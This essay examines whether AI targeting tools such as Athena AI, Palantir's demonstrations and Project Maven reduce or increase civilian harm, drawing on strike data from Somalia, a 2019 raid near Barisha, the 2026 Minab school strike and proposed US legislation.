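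Australia has also developed a system, Athena AI, with this function. It looks for protected symbols, non-combatants and signs of surrender or injury, and alerts an operator when a person or object can't be targeted. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how Athena AI's developers worked through scenarios from a former military lawyer and produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework. One author works for the company behind the system. The article covers the design process and leaves thorough performance testing for later.

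The same technology can help find targets. In a product sheet, Athena AI (2023) promised better compliance with the law and faster "sensor to effector" cycles, meaning less time between detecting something and acting on it. A drone maker then used Athena AI on thermal video from a night flight for target recognition and battle tracking, according to Defence Connect's *Red Cat announces thermal imaging success with Athena AI*. In June 2026, the Australian Department of Defence (2026) described a trial with British and American partners in which engineers and soldiers worked to improve aided target recognition. Better recognition could help protect civilians, but success at finding targets doesn't show that a system reliably warns people against striking the wrong ones.

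American software now includes tools close to two of the study's ideas. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a June 2025 demonstration by the data company Palantir. One tool detects transient civilians, and another searches around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The search always includes the military's global list of sites not to strike, which can be out of date, and users can add other data. In Kabul, the search might have flagged homes near the car, but a search around the strike location alone would not have revealed the driver's earlier stop at the aid organisation. The demonstration produced no measurements of how many civilians the tools find or miss.

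The most informative test so far concerns the people using such tools. In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian cadets short videos of a stranger carrying either a weapon or a harmless object towards friendly troops. The cadets had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels imitating those of Athena AI, and some of these labels were deliberately wrong.

The labels had no statistically significant effect. In the clearer footage, cadets decided correctly 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with none and 75.9 per cent with wrong ones. The object the person held mattered much more. In the researchers' model, the chance of a correct decision about a stranger in military clothing with a wrong label was 94 per cent if he held a rifle and 32 per cent if he held an oddly shaped camera. Mistaking a camera for a weapon is much the same error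 as mistaking a sickle for a gun, and the labels did not measurably reduce it.

This is weaker evidence against protective AI than it may seem. Across all the clips, half the labels were wrong, so cadets had good reason to ignore them, and many said they stopped trusting the labels after seeing one mistake. They also had about 20 seconds to watch each clip, which some found too slow to feel urgent. In a companion article, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues warn against assuming that the result would hold in real combat. The experiment does show that accurate software can fail to protect anyone if its users disregard it. An automatic pause might be harder to disregard than a label, but the clips did not include one.

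## AI already used in targeting: fewer mistakes or more

Project Maven's image-recognition software reached American forces in the field in December 2017. Eight months later, Lewis published a set of warnings about military AI, *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018). It starts with the fears people raise most often: that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for them, and that they can't tell soldiers from civilians. Lewis judged that these problems posed a low risk of civilian casualties in practice, because the AI of the time could do only narrow tasks and militaries would use it within a larger system of rules, planning and supervision.

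That reasoning is partly out of date, because the Pentagon has since started using general-purpose chatbots in targeting. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer declared under oath in June 2026 that a version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to strikes on Iran. Grok worked within the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines Maven's data feeds.

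Lewis worried more about ordinary failings, such as biased training data and operators trusting a system too much or using it for something it wasn't designed to do. He also warned that AI could make it harder to know why someone had become a target. He compared this to "signature strikes", in which the US used drones in Pakistan to attack people who fitted the pattern of a militant group, without knowing who they were. Some of those strikes hit civilians, including several hostages. Lewis wanted policy to rule out using AI in this way.

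Lewis noted that governments were debating weapons that fire on their own while paying less attention to AI that advises people, although Maven was already in use. The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons still have this focus. The definition under discussion in November 2026 requires one system to both select and strike a target, which excludes Maven. Lewis now leads Defense Department projects on AI safety, according to CNA.

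### How a machine's mistake gets through

Lewis's example of overconfidence was again the Patriot system that mistook a US Navy jet for a missile in 2003. His August 2018 paper differs from his March 2018 report on the final step. In the later account, the system recommended the jet as a target rather than firing automatically, and the operator approved the attack despite having information that the jet wasn't a missile. In both accounts, the operator failed to use information that could have revealed the system's error.

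The number of mistakes depends heavily on how well a person checks the machine's output, as an invented example shows. If a machine wrongly labels 1 in 100 objects as targets and a person catches nine in ten of these errors, 1 object in 1,000 gets through as a false target. If the person usually defers to the machine and catches only one error in ten, 9 in 1,000 get through, nine times as many with the same machine.

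Crootof gives an older example of this deference, which is called automation bias. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes marked an Iranian passenger plane with the icon for a fighter jet. The crew had data that contradicted the icon but shot the plane down, killing 290 civilians.

A related problem is confirmation bias, the tendency to read new facts as support for what one already believes. Crootof thinks it contributed to two American strikes in Afghanistan, on a medical facility in 2015 and in Kabul in 2021. Neither mistake required AI, but AI can supply the initial belief. If it labels a house a headquarters, for example, a crew may take every visitor for a fighter.

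The label may also rest on bad data. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Recognition software makes its own errors. In early tests, the Maven Smart System correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy dropped to 30 per cent in snowfall. These figures are old, and they are a poor measure of the danger to civilians because a single accuracy figure doesn't separate failures to spot a tank from errors that may get civilians killed, such as labelling a bus as a tank.

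### More accurate attacks, but more of them

Even if AI makes each attack less likely to be a mistake, it can increase the total harm by making more attacks possible. For misidentification, the relation is:

expected victims = attacks × chance of misidentification × victims per mistaken attack

Suppose a force carries out 1,000 attacks, 4 per cent of them are misidentifications, and each mistake kills or injures five people. That makes 200 victims. If AI halves the error rate to 2 per cent but the force carries out 3,000 attacks, there are 300 victims. To keep the number at 200, the error rate would have to fall by two-thirds if attacks tripled, and by nine-tenths if they increased tenfold.

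A tenfold rise is realistic. According to Just Security, the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven. The sworn declaration about Grok describes strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. Many people work on targets at the same time, so we can't infer from this rate how long anyone spent checking each one.

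The error rate may also depend on the number of attacks. If a force attacks its best-supported targets first, it will have weaker evidence for the later ones. Lewis observed that communication breakdowns are common in military operations but often do no harm, because people notice and correct them over time. He was writing about autonomous weapons that are out of contact, but a very fast targeting process could also leave people too little time to correct errors. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval alone might not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

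But more attacks don't always mean more harm overall, since some might replace artillery fire that would have killed more civilians, or help end a war sooner. The relation also leaves out collateral damage, which AI could raise or lower separately.

### A vehicle near Barisha

One strike suggests how detection software can contribute to a mistake. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept with Airwars, describes the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. Most surveillance was aimed at Baghdadi's compound. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends.

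Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat lost his right arm, and both of his friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people misidentified it as a threat. Without the detection, they might never have noticed the vehicle. The same detection could have served as one of the protective alerts that Lewis and Ilachinski later proposed, warning the commander that possible civilians were approaching. A more accurate detector would not have changed the outcome unless it had also helped the commander judge who was inside.

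Maven was meant to speed up targeting, but its other functions could also be used to protect civilians. Shabibi (2026) lists pattern-of-life analysis among them in the version of *Maven's dawn* on Airwars' site. Lewis and Ilachinski wanted such analysis to be used to protect civilians.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven also arrived in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before and after, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results. The ratios in the last column and the deaths per strike are calculated from those figures.

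| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at the earlier level, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

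The evidence that strikes became more dangerous to civilians is weaker than the evidence that they became more frequent. About 9 of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians, compared with a little over 30 of the 153 later ones. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Looser rules for strikes in Somalia are also a good alternative explanation for both changes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened this rule and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Intercept (2019) reported that attacks had at least tripled under Trump and linked mistakes to the looser rules. Even without AI, such a change would likely lead to more strikes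 and a larger share that harmed civilians.

The Somalia figures don't separate misidentification from collateral damage either, so they can't show whether mistakes of the kind Lewis studies became more common. The death counts are also disputed. The Intercept reported in 2020 that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations there, although the command's internal documents listed allegations of at least 18 killed or wounded in the first half of 2019. An older Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from declared or likely US actions. The new minimum for just four years is 104, so the two counts presumably include different strikes.

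Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that AI's role is nearly impossible to establish because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. He concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is fair, but the same data don't show that Maven increased the harm per strike either.

According to Manson, early versions of the software had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. They may have done better in Somalia, because the developers first trained the software on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described the country to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

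An analyst would need to compare strikes with and without Maven, under the same rules and in similar places, to isolate the effect of AI. The military can at least sometimes tell whether a strike used AI. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error in a February 2024 strike, US Central Command replied that it had investigated and found no indication that AI was used in the targeting.

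### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, Iran. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war. Common Dreams reports that at least 175 people died, mostly children, and Inside Story puts the toll at nearly 200 children and adults.

In March, the New York Times reported investigators' preliminary finding that US forces were responsible and had made a targeting mistake. Later reporting, which Just Security summarises, indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If this is right, the strike was a misidentification with an unusually simple cause, which was out-of-date information about the site rather than a misreading of someone's behaviour.

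The Pentagon has been slow to publish what it knows about the strike on a school in Iran. It opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded the findings in July. In September, *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, cited officials involved in the investigation as saying that the US knew within hours that it was responsible. Iran has an interest in this story, so the account needs confirmation from the Pentagon's own findings.

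AI's role in the strike is unclear. Democratic lawmakers asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had checked that identification. As of Just Security's summer article, nobody had publicly attributed the strike to an AI error.

How to prevent another such strike depends on the answer. If image-recognition software misidentified the school as a military building, the military needs better software or a better check on its output. But if Maven passed along an old record, its AI may have worked as designed, and someone needed to update the record. Reports of outdated intelligence fit the second possibility better, but they are also consistent with AI having played no part. A tool that searches for schools near a target, like the one Palantir demonstrated in 2025, would have helped only if its data were newer than the target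 record and someone acted on the warning.

### Blaming the technology or the process

Crootof argues that the main fault lies in how the Pentagon chooses targets, whether or not it uses AI. The two mistaken strikes in Afghanistan support her view, because people made much the same errors there and AI was not the cause. She also thinks AI creates new errors and magnifies old ones, but that careful design can mitigate most of these problems if the military is committed to it.

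The Pentagon's case for AI is mainly about speed and scale. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks (*Written Statement for the Record*). He said the systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also argued that AI can search large datasets faster than an analyst, and often more accurately.

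Some of this could protect civilians. Before Maven, Stanley said, analysts spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video and switching between disconnected screens. Tired people miss things. In Uruzgan, the analysts' report of children never reached the ground force, and a shared system might have delivered it. A Palantir spokesperson told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. But Stanley gave no error rates and did not discuss civilian harm. The number of targets struck measures output, and would be the same even if the rate of misidentification had doubled.

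The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved in August 2022, included instructions to use AI tools to reduce the risk to civilians. According to Crootof, the department then issued a formal policy, hired about 166 people and set up institutions to carry it out. She writes that under Hegseth the Pentagon scrapped the policies, eliminated the positions and closed the institutions. Just Security describes the change more mildly, as a significant cut in the resources for assessing harm.

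Crootof links these cuts to the deaths in Minab, but it isn't clear that the lost staff would have prevented them. If commanders bypassed warnings they already had, they might also have bypassed warnings from a civilian protection office. But an office with enough authority might have insisted that someone recheck the record.

Such checks are possible even at high volume. If a person needs half an hour to check whether the information about a target is current, checking 1,000 targets a day would take 500 hours, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. Some targets would need much longer, but a department that can strike 13,000 targets can afford to hire more checkers. It is less clear whether commanders who value speed would wait for the results.

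Senators introduced several bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Elissa Slotkin's bill would require evidence that AI systems used in decisions about force make no more errors than trained human operators, which resembles the comparison Lewis proposed in 2018. Adam Schiff's would require tests in realistic settings with civilians present. Both would provide evidence that is missing from the record of Maven so far. But a limit on the error rate doesn't limit the number of errors. A force whose AI was exactly as accurate as its human operators would probably still make ten times as many mistakes if it attacked ten times as many targets.
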